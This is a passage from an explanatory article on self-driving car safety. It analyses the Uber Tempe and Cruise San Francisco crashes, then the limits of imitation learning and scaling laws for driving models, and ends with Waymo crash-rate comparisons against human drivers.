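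Judging by the lane widths in the report, she walked about 30 feet in those 5.6 seconds, a brisk but ordinary pace. A program that ignored the labels and extended her recent path in a straight line would probably have predicted the collision several seconds ahead.

The unknown label did not help, because the software gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Even the label "pedestrian" might not have been enough, because the software did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crossing might want to cross the road. It could still predict that from a pedestrian's movement, but only if it kept the label long enough, and it never labeled her a pedestrian.

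Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its test drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing in the middle of a block. Uber trained the drivers for such crossings, using motorised dummies on a closed course. The woman's crossing was an edge case only in Koopman's sense, an ordinary event that the software's designers had not provided for.

### The second before braking

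When the unknown object first appeared partly in the car's lane, the software planned a path around it to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, steering around it was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human driver took over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

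After the second had passed, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests how much this mattered. When the delay began, the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², its speed at impact would have been

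√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 metres per second, or about 17 mph

But because of the limit on how fast braking could increase, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s². Removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Together, the delay and the limit made the automatic brakes almost useless in a sudden emergency.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber turned it off during automated driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk with its system on, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a test track with a standard Volvo,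 which either missed the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

### The driver and the company

Uber's design relied on the person in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause.

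The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly, and for doing too little about their complacency. It traced all of these failures to an inadequate safety culture. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this driver's. The division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. The NTSB also listed two other factors: the woman, who had taken methamphetamine, crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona did too little to oversee testing.

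Research on automation shows that people get worse at noticing a system's failures as those failures become rarer. This is a particular problem in the long tail, because as a car gets better at common situations, its human supervisor has less reason to stay alert for the rare ones.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, pulled away from a green light in San Francisco with a human-driven Nissan beside it. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, apparently because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 22 mph, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and fled.

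The Cruise robotaxi hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. It had begun braking a quarter of a second earlier and was still moving at 18.6 mph. A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She was badly injured but survived, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

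Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator, with parts of Exponent's analysis blacked out.

### How pulling over became the harmful choice

The second movement was a minimal risk manoeuvre, the default action a driverless car takes when it cannot continue normally. The manoeuvre is supposed to end in a "minimal risk condition". *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the term overstates the safety of the result, because the usual definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

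Cruise had several such defaults. After a moderate fault, the car pulled over at a safe place. If it completely lost its main driving functions, it stopped in its lane. After a collision, the response depended partly on what the car had hit and which part of the car was hit. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, and to move to the outermost lane and stop after a side impact with a person.

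Pulling over is reasonable in most side collisions, because the other party is beside the car rather than under it. A car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another crash or block an ambulance. Robotaxis that stopped in the street had already held up traffic and emergency crews in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that criticism of those incidents may have influenced the design.

To work out where the impact had occurred, the software used the woman's last tracked position. She was lying so close to the car that its body hid most of her from the laser sensors, which could detect only one raised leg pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision.

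The woman's classification had become intermittent after the Nissan hit her, but that was not the problem, because Cruise's software treated any small or unclassified object in a collision as a vulnerable person. This was a sensible way to handle an unknown object, but the software apparently had no equally cautious answer when the location of the impact was uncertain. According to Exponent, it estimated whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right, and the published text mentions no option for "unclear" or "underneath".

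The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it could have completed its manoeuvre by staying where it was. But a second error, in its map of that lane's edge, led the software to search for another place to stop. If the software had identified the collision type correctly or the map had been right, the car would probably not have moved.

A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. The car eventually stopped because her body resisted its movement, which made the wheels turn at different speeds and triggered a fault response. Without that response, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

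Remote assistants, who advise driverless cars from a distance, did not prevent this. They connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what they saw.

Koopman thinks the car should have waited for them, and a comparison of the risks supports this. Suppose one in 1,000 cars that hit a person traps that person underneath, and one in 100,000 cars that wait half a minute in their lane has another serious crash. Driving off immediately would then be 100 times as likely to cause serious harm as waiting. These numbers are invented, but waiting would have to be very dangerous to justify moving before anyone knows where the injured person is. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

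### Whether the robotaxi could have avoided her

The first impact is more disputed. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the woman completely if it had started braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. A human driver could not have reacted that quickly. Exponent also concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her.

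That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, and braking to a stop from the robotaxi's speed takes about 1.2 seconds. A car that started braking within a second of the first collision would have stopped well short of her.

About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, its predictions already put her and the Nissan on a possible collision course, but the planner checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way. Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane. The software predicted that she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived, but California law requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care when they approach someone in a crosswalk.

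Cruise employees called it unrealistic to expect a car to track a pedestrian through such an accident. The chief executive called the crash an "edge case" when justifying the decision to keep the fleet running. The exact sequence, in which a pedestrian was thrown from one car into the path of another, was certainly unusual, but engineers don't have to foresee it to decide that a car should brake when someone is hit in the next lane.

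### Indecision and a wrong decision

Uber's software kept changing its label for an object, and Cruise's misidentified the type of collision and acted on that mistake. In both cases, the software had evidence that its interpretation of the scene was unreliable. If a classifier changes an object's label from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle within three seconds, it does not recognise the object. A pedestrian who disappears from tracking just after a car has hit her is probably still nearby. Neither system was designed to respond to such evidence by abstaining, which would have meant slowing down in Tempe and staying still in San Francisco.

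Abstaining has a risk, because labels can also change when nothing is wrong, and a car that brakes every time one does may be hit from behind. Uber had tried to avoid this kind of problem with its one-second delay. When it later removed the delay, it reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result is weak evidence about faster roads.

### What the companies and regulators changed

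Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. Uber set up a separate safety department and resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds. The new software allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, and braked even if it could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided hitting the woman.

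The simulation tested the software on a case its designers knew about by then. Of the changes, keeping the track is the most likely to help in situations nobody has anticipated, because it works for any moving object the classifier fails to recognise, while allowing for jaywalkers fixes only one gap.

The NTSB can recommend rules but not impose them. It asked the federal road safety agency to require developers to submit safety assessments, which were voluntary at the time, and asked Arizona to review applications before allowing tests. Arizona still had no such process when the NTSB published its report.

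In San Francisco, regulators reacted to both the crash and Cruise's conduct afterward. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the day after the crash. Staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but they did not point it out, and poor internet connections disrupted several of the meetings. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledged that one reason the department gave was that the company had not told it about the dragging.

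Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone, but the firm's lawyers did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) adds that the firm was working for both Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, and that its report contained almost nothing about the dealings between them.

Cruise stopped its driverless service and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Koopman recommended that after a collision, a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is known, including anyone who might be underneath it. This rule would also cover a cyclist or child whom the sensors had lost, while correcting the map would have helped only on that stretch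 of road.

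## Learning to drive from one recorded answer, 2016 to 2026

Engineers could correct the instructions that worsened the Tempe and San Francisco crashes only after the crashes had revealed them. Many developers hoped to stop writing such instructions. People drive around fallen branches and double-parked vans every day, so a model trained on enough recorded driving might learn the exceptions as well as the rules. The basic method, imitation learning, trains a model to reproduce human drivers' recorded actions. In 2016, the chipmaker NVIDIA showed that a network could learn to steer from camera images alone, though Nebot and Berrio Perez note that early systems of this kind handled only fairly simple highway driving.

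In *Autonomy 2.0*, Jain, Del Pero and colleagues (2021), who worked on self-driving cars at the ride-hailing company Lyft, sought to explain why the technology always seemed to be five years away. Networks already did most of the perception and prediction, but planners still chose the path that scored best on a formula people had written. Each new scenario needed new terms and weights, and moving to another city could take person-years of retuning. Jain and colleagues proposed training the planner, and the simulator that tests it, on recordings of human driving. Mastering the long tail would then mean collecting a large enough data set and retraining. They expected this to take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, because American drivers have only about five crashes per million miles, and they wanted to gather the data from ordinary cars with cheap cameras.

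Tesla has come close to carrying out this plan. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. But by 2026, even supporters of end-to-end driving did not expect recordings alone to be enough. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe imitation as the first of two training stages. It produces a model that drives well in common situations but struggles in rare ones. Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning on edge cases from the fleet and simulators, rewarding safe and smooth driving. NVIDIA also runs a rule-based system alongside its end-to-end model and switches to it when the model's confidence drops.

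### The average of two good answers

One problem with recordings has nothing to do with rarity. Suppose an obstacle lies ahead on a wide road. Half the recorded drivers pass 2 metres to the left of its centre and half pass 2 metres to the right. Engineers often train a network to minimise squared error, the square of the distance between its path and the recorded one. If the network's path passes x metres to the right of the centre, then

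average squared error = ½ × (x − 2)² + ½ × (x + 2)² = x² + 4

Driving straight into the obstacle (x = 0) gives a mean squared error of 4. Either safe path gives 8, because it matches half the drivers exactly and is 4 metres away from the other half. Training therefore pushes the network towards a crash that no driver in the recordings chose.

More recordings do not help, because a million evenly split drivers have the same average path as a hundred. If three-quarters of them pass on the left, the best output is 1 metre to the left, which may still clip the obstacle. Minimising plain distance instead of squared distance would fix that case, because the best output would then be the majority's path. But with an even split, every position between the two safe paths, including the obstacle's, has the same average error of 2 metres.

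Navigation commands remove some of the ambiguity. Because the model in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) outputs a single path, it also receives the type, distance and angle of the next turn or lane change. This information separates drivers who turned left at a junction from those who went straight on, but it doesn't determine which side of a mattress in the road to pass.

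A more general remedy is to predict several paths, each with a probability. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe a Waymo model that builds a path from a fixed list of small movements, much as a language model builds a sentence from words. Training scores the model on the probability it gave to each recorded movement:

loss = −ln(probability of what the driver did)

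For simplicity, this example treats each way past the obstacle as one movement. A model that gives left and right a probability of one half each has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. If it gives left, right and straight into the obstacle one third each, the loss rises to ln 3, about 1.10. If it is certain of left, its loss is infinite whenever a driver went right. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the share of drivers who went each way, with zero probability on driving into the obstacle.

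The car still has to follow one path. In Waymo's simulations, the model samples 128 paths and the software chooses the one closest on average to the rest, with an adjustment that favours progress along the route. The selection works roughly like a vote. If 70 paths pass on the left and 58 on the right, a left-hand path is on average 1.8 metres from the sampled paths and a right-hand path 2.2 metres, so the car goes left.

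But choosing a path by its distance from the others can again select the middle one. Suppose the model samples 64 paths to the left of an obstacle, 63 to the right and one straight into it. The last path is 2 metres from all the others, so it ties with the left-hand paths for the smallest average distance. The method is safe only if the model almost never generates a path that crashes. Developers could discard any path that hits something, but they would have to write that rule by hand. The method also favours what most drivers would do, which may not be the safest response.

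### Signal and noise in the tail

Mobileye argued in May 2026 that ambiguity in common situations can also make rare ones harder to learn. Its executives Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua had been sceptical of end-to-end driving for a decade. Their 2016 paper *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* pointed out that just checking that a system fails less than once in a million cases takes on the order of a million examples, and that training it probably takes far more. Dividing the task can reduce the number of examples needed. Few images show another vehicle dangerously close, but a detector can learn to recognise vehicles from ordinary traffic. A second module then only has to judge whether a detected vehicle is in a dangerous position.

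The 2026 argument imagines that 90% of training examples show one common situation with two correct responses, which drivers choose at random. A network that gives each response a probability of one half has nothing left to learn about this situation. Yet every new example still nudges it towards whichever response the driver happened to choose. The nudges cancel on average, but their sum wanders like a random walk. A rare situation with one correct response has probability p at each training step and always pushes the network in the same direction. After T steps,

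signal ≈ p × T

noise ≈ √(T ÷ d)

Here d is the number of dimensions of the input, meaning how many numbers describe it. The random nudges spread over d directions, so only about 1 ÷ √d of each one interferes with what the network needs to learn about the rare situation. To learn it reliably, the network needs a signal at least as large as the noise:

p × T ≥ √(T ÷ d), so T ≥ 1 ÷ (d × p²)

With d = 1,000, the formula gives these results:

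| Probability of the rare case | Training steps needed | Times the case appears in them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁵ | 10 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁹ | 1,000 |

A case that is 100 times rarer takes 10,000 times as many steps. The arithmetic resembles Liu and Feng's curse of rarity, but Mobileye attributes the noise to common situations with several good answers. If drivers always responded to those situations the same way, the nudges would fade once the network had learned the response. The formula is useful only for cases rarer than one in d, because for more common cases it gives fewer steps than it takes to encounter the case once.

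Mobileye then works out how fast the total error falls. It assumes that the rare cases follow a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common case has a probability proportional to i^(−β), with β greater than 1. A smaller β means a heavier tail. If the network has learned every case more common than the i-th, its error ε is the combined probability of the rest:

ε ∝ i^(1 − β), so p ∝ ε^(β ÷ (β − 1))

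Putting this p into the formula for T gives

T ∝ 1 ÷ (d × ε^(2β ÷ (β − 1))), so ε ∝ T^(−(β − 1) ÷ (2β)) for a fixed d

With β = 2, the error falls as T^(−0.25), so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. With β = 1.25, it falls as T^(−0.1), so halving it takes 1,024 times as many.

The long tail accounts for only part of this. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) analyses a learner that memorises noise-free examples. On the same distribution, the learner's exponent is (β − 1) ÷ β, twice Mobileye's. Halving the error therefore takes 4 times as much data with β = 2 and 32 times as much with β = 1.25, and noise squares both multiples.

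### How far the argument reaches

Mobileye proves its result for a network with a single hidden layer, in which the correct label of each rare case can be unrelated to the others, so learning one case reveals nothing about the next. On real roads, however, a network that has learned to avoid a sofa may well avoid a mattress too. Mobileye conjectures that deeper networks would learn even more slowly, but they could also learn faster by using features that the cases share.

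The random walk also requires common examples to keep changing the weights the network uses for rare ones. In the finished network Mobileye constructs, the hidden units for rare cases are off during common examples, and a unit of this type does not change while it is off. The noise would therefore stop once the network reached this arrangement. Mobileye does not calculate how long that takes.

A heavy tail also slows some kinds of learning more than others. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) finds that rare features determine how fast a network learns a classification task, but change only the level its error approaches when it learns to predict the next item in a sequence. Waymo's planner predicts one movement after another, so its task is more like sequence prediction than classification.

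Mobileye's evidence for such slow learning in practice comes from language models. It says that the "Chinchilla law" gives an exponent below 0.1. With an exponent of 0.1, reducing the error a hundredfold would take 10²⁰ times as much data. But the original paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced a model named Chinchilla, reports much larger exponents:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

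N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in how the researchers had fitted this formula and put the data exponent at about 0.37. Reducing the data term a hundredfold takes about 14 million times as much data with the original exponent and less than 300,000 times as much with the corrected one. Both increases are enormous, but they are more than twelve orders of magnitude below Mobileye's. More data cannot bring the loss below the constant 1.69.

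Mobileye's exponent of 0.1 is close to those in an older study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which found 0.095 for data and 0.076 for model size. That study used formulas without a floor, which tends to make the fitted exponents smaller. None of these studies measured driving, and Mobileye did not estimate β from driving data. It shows that β = 1.25 would produce an exponent of 0.1, whereas Chinchilla's 0.28 would correspond to a β of about 2.3, a much lighter tail.

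Mobileye also sells driving systems that compete with end-to-end ones. In a companion post, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, present its alternative, Scenario Boosting. They give the example of a motorcyclist lying in the road. A model that fails every time it meets this scene adds almost nothing to its average error, because the scene is so rare. Scenario Boosting therefore trains the model to reduce

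the largest value, over all scenarios, of the average error across variations of that scenario

A software agent called Meteor examines the model's failures and hypothesizes a pattern, such as missing pedestrians whose legs are hidden. Meteor then searches a database for similar scenes, or generates them, and checks whether the failure recurs. If it does, the model trains on those scenes. This is a sensible way to strengthen a weak signal, but the post gives no figures for how much it improves driving. Meteor also needs a failure to start from, so it would not have found the kangaroo problem from recordings without kangaroos.

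### Memorising single examples

Some situations will appear only once in the recordings, however many miles a company collects. Engineers traditionally tried to stop models from fitting such oddities, in order to keep them focused on general patterns. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that under certain assumptions a model has to memorise them to get close to the best possible accuracy. Feldman defined memorisation by comparing two training runs:

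memorisation of an example = chance of giving its label after training with it − chance after training without it

If a model gives the recorded response to a horse-drawn carriage 90% of the time when trained on that recording and 10% of the time when trained without it, the value is 0.8.

Suppose a data set contains n scenes and only one shows a carriage. Memorising that example is worthwhile if carriages appear in roughly one scene in n, because the car will probably meet more of them, but it gains almost nothing if they are far rarer. In a long-tailed distribution, the kinds of scene with a frequency near one in n together make up a large share of all scenes, so a model that ignored kinds appearing only once in its data would lose considerable accuracy. One example isn't enough to distinguish these kinds from much rarer ones, so the model has to memorise both.

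Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from a distribution of 50,000 kinds, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1 ÷ i. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With ten equally common labels, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a model that does not fit the single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher. The 15% agrees with Good's 1953 estimate, which gives a 17% chance that the next example is of a new kind. A guess among ten labels is wrong nine times in ten, so the expected error from new kinds is about 15%.

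The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments with images and text have supported the theory, but says it is unclear how widely such results apply. Like Mobileye, Feldman assumes that a model often can't work out a rare label from its other examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues more hopefully that models can combine the rare examples they have memorised. A car that had memorised one flooded road and one fallen cable might then cope with a cable in a flood, though it could still misread a hand-held stop sign.

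In driving, the one recorded response may also be a bad one. If the only driver recorded meeting a carriage panicked and swerved into the oncoming lane, a model that memorised the example would learn to do the same. Feldman shows that memorising remains worthwhile when some labels are wrong, provided the recorded label is still the most likely to be right, but that condition may not hold when drivers are startled.

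Feldman's theory also implies that compressing a model, which limits how much it can memorise, reduces accuracy most on uncommon groups. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe developers training a smaller driving model to copy a larger one, a process called distillation, before sending the smaller model to cars. The smaller model could keep nearly the same average score while losing some of what the larger one had memorised.

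Mobileye's calculation suggests that one pass through the recordings would often fail to memorise an example that appears only once. In a billion steps, a case needs about 1,000 appearances to match the noise. Training repeatedly on the same recordings may help. Feldman cites networks that learned the labels of more than 90% of the images in a large collection even though the labels were random, so they must have memorised them. But a network that can reproduce a recording may not respond well to a similar scene on the road.

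### States that no driver recorded

A model that copies human drivers almost perfectly can still fail, because its mistakes change the situations it faces next. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and pointing one degree away from the direction of its lane drifts sideways at about 35 centimetres per second. If its side starts 80 centimetres from the lane line, it reaches the line in about 2.3 seconds. Attentive drivers correct such a drift early, so the recordings contain few examples of how to return from the edge. The model is therefore more likely to make another mistake there, which can take it even further from its training data. Engineers call this mismatch covariate shift.

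The errors add up quickly. Imagine a model that takes ten steps a second and makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000 while the situation is familiar. If it recovered immediately every time, ten seconds of driving would contain 0.1 bad steps on average. If its first mistake instead took it into states it could not handle, every later step would also be bad. The chance that step t is bad would then be about 0.001 × t, so the average number of bad steps would be

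0.001 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) ≈ 5

Doubling the driving time doubles the first number and roughly quadruples the second. Recordings of careful drivers make the problem worse in one respect, because they contain fewer examples of recovering from mistakes.

Researchers can miss the problem if they test only in open loop, which means comparing the model's path with the recorded one and then moving on to the next recorded scene. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator and must deal with the results of its own actions. Naumann and colleagues tried both. Their open-loop results kept improving up to 8,192 hours of training data, the most they used. In closed loop, the average distance before the car left the drivable area stopped improving at 256 hours, when it was around 1 kilometre. The closed-loop test used two highway scenarios with little traffic, where the main task was staying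 in the lane.

Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to covariate shift. Another possible cause is that the model learned from real camera images but drove using simulated ones, although altering the training images to reduce this difference did not remove the plateau.

*Lao Siji* (2026) found a similar conflict between the two tests. It adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to driving in scenes reconstructed from recordings. Among a group of related models, the one with longer imitation training stayed closest to the recorded paths but added the most at-fault failures. Removing a block of additional imitation examples improved the driving score. The replayed vehicles in the simulator do not react, so a car that sets off late from a stop can be hit from behind by a vehicle whose real driver would have waited.

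One remedy, called DAgger (dataset aggregation), is to let the model drive, record the states it reaches, add the right actions for those states and retrain. If the car drifts, the new examples would show how to steer back to the centre of the lane. Jain and colleagues had already warned about accumulating errors in 2021 and proposed training the model inside a simulator, where it would face the results of its own mistakes. Such training goes beyond copying a log because the right answer has to come from something other than the original recording.

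### How driving improves with more data

By 2025, companies had enough recordings to measure what more data buys. Naumann and colleagues used NVIDIA recordings from more than ten countries and increased the training set from 16 to 8,192 hours. They measured the distance between the predicted and recorded positions three seconds ahead, scaled so that the largest error was 1, and fitted the formula

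error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396)

The exponent is about four times the one Mobileye describes as typical. Even so, Naumann and colleagues estimated that improving on the 8,192-hour result by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of data, and that improving on it by 5% would take 273,000 more. So much data is needed mostly because the error is already close to the floor. At 8,192 hours the formula gives an error of about 0.581, only 0.038 above the floor, so a 5% improvement would remove roughly three-quarters of the error that more data could still remove.

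Part of the floor may come from drivers who made different choices in the same situation, which no single path can match. Model size also matters, since a network with a larger image-processing part needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller network's result at 8,192 hours. The extrapolation is therefore a poor guide to how much data bigger models would need, but Naumann and colleagues' formulas had tended to underestimate how much the smaller one required.

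Waymo's results are more encouraging and conflict with NVIDIA's plateau. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models of different sizes using 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Prediction error fell as a power law with training compute, and so did the number of failures in closed-loop simulation. Unlike NVIDIA's model, Waymo's received a map and a list of tracked road users instead of camera images, sampled many paths instead of predicting one, and drove among simulated road users, some of which could react. Any of these differences might explain the better result, so NVIDIA's plateau is not strong evidence of a general limit on imitation.

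The Waymo study also weakens Mobileye's case, but it does not show that more data solves the long tail. A run counts as a failure if the car causes a collision or travels much more or less far than the human driver did. Fewer failures can therefore mean more human-like progress as well as safer driving. The test scenes were varied and chosen to be interesting, but the results do not separate rare situations from common ones. NVIDIA's and Waymo's error measures could both improve steadily while a model learned almost nothing about hand-held stop signs.

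Baniodeh and colleagues found that the best way to use ten times the computing power was to make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on 2.8 times as many examples. For a given amount of computing power, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model and was trained on correspondingly more data. They suspect that driving models need more examples because the less common kinds of driving appear so rarely.

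Changing what the model learns from each recording may help as much as adding recordings. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) trains a model to predict how the scene will develop as well as the path to drive, and reports that this increases the benefit of additional data. The later scene gives the model far more to learn from than the recorded path, which is only a few numbers.

The choice of recordings matters too. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a study in which adding rare scenarios worked better than adding random ones, as both Mobileye and Liu and Feng would expect. *OpenLongTail* (2026) uses existing videos of rare events to generate the views a car's other cameras would have recorded. Training on the generated views raised a model's average score on 53 simulated rare events from 0.534 to 0.748, close to the 0.764 it reached with real recordings from several cameras. The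 model trained on generated views had no collisions, but if the 53 events were independent, this would show only, with 95% confidence, that it crashes in fewer than about 6% of such situations.

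## Robotaxis meet the tail at scale, 2024 to 2026

While researchers were measuring how well learned planners copied recorded driving, Waymo's driverless cars were carrying passengers through city traffic. By 2026 the cars had driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison with human drivers. They had also failed repeatedly in a few unusual situations, sometimes after an update meant to fix the problem.

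### The fleets in late 2026

Waymo offers driverless rides in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that a recall in November 2026 covered more than 4,400 of its cars. In California alone, the cars completed 1,528,823 rides in September, or about 357,000 a week. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, adds that they carry no passenger for nearly half their miles.

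Tesla, Amazon's subsidiary Zoox and Chinese companies such as Baidu and Pony AI also run robotaxi services. Uber and Pony AI plan to deploy 2,000 robotaxis in Europe, according to news published alongside The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). But nearly all the evidence on crash rates is about Waymo, because it is the only company in the American data that publishes its driverless mileage, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without the mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, so it can include every company that reports crashes to the federal government, but it can't show whether any of them crashes more or less often than people do.

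### Crash rates against human drivers

The best independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. It uses the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. Companies report even trivial contact, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the raw counts are not comparable. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard.

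Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. With only 64 crashes, chance alone puts the 95% range for that reduction at roughly 60% to 76%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

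Waymo publishes a larger comparison of its own, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It takes the human crash rates from police records in the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The ranges in the table come from a separate calculation that treats the human rate as exactly known.

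| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

The company's choice of method doesn't seem to explain the result. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction would still be 74%. IIHS used different methods and found 81% fewer injury crashes. Robotaxis are also newer than the average car and often empty, which could account for some of the difference. However, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer injury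 claims than recent human-driven models, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general.

The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries on its streets, but it is less helpful for judging whether a robotaxi handles an odd situation as well as an alert driver would. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

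Almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided would have been collisions with other vehicles at ordinary intersections. At the human rate, the cars would have had 404 of these crashes, and they had 15. Front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below the human rate, probably because a careful car can do little about the driver behind it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

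Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's death rate with that of human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in the 271 million miles Waymo has driven. Waymo says it does not yet have the mileage to detect a difference, so it counts deaths together with serious injuries. Its mileage is close to the 275 million death-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's RAND calculation, but the total combines miles driven by many software versions.

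The cars have also driven too few freeway miles to compare freeway crashes, so Waymo limits the human benchmark to surface streets. None of its cities gets much snow either. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also object that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance and that catastrophic crashes are rare.

### Failures that a crash count leaves out

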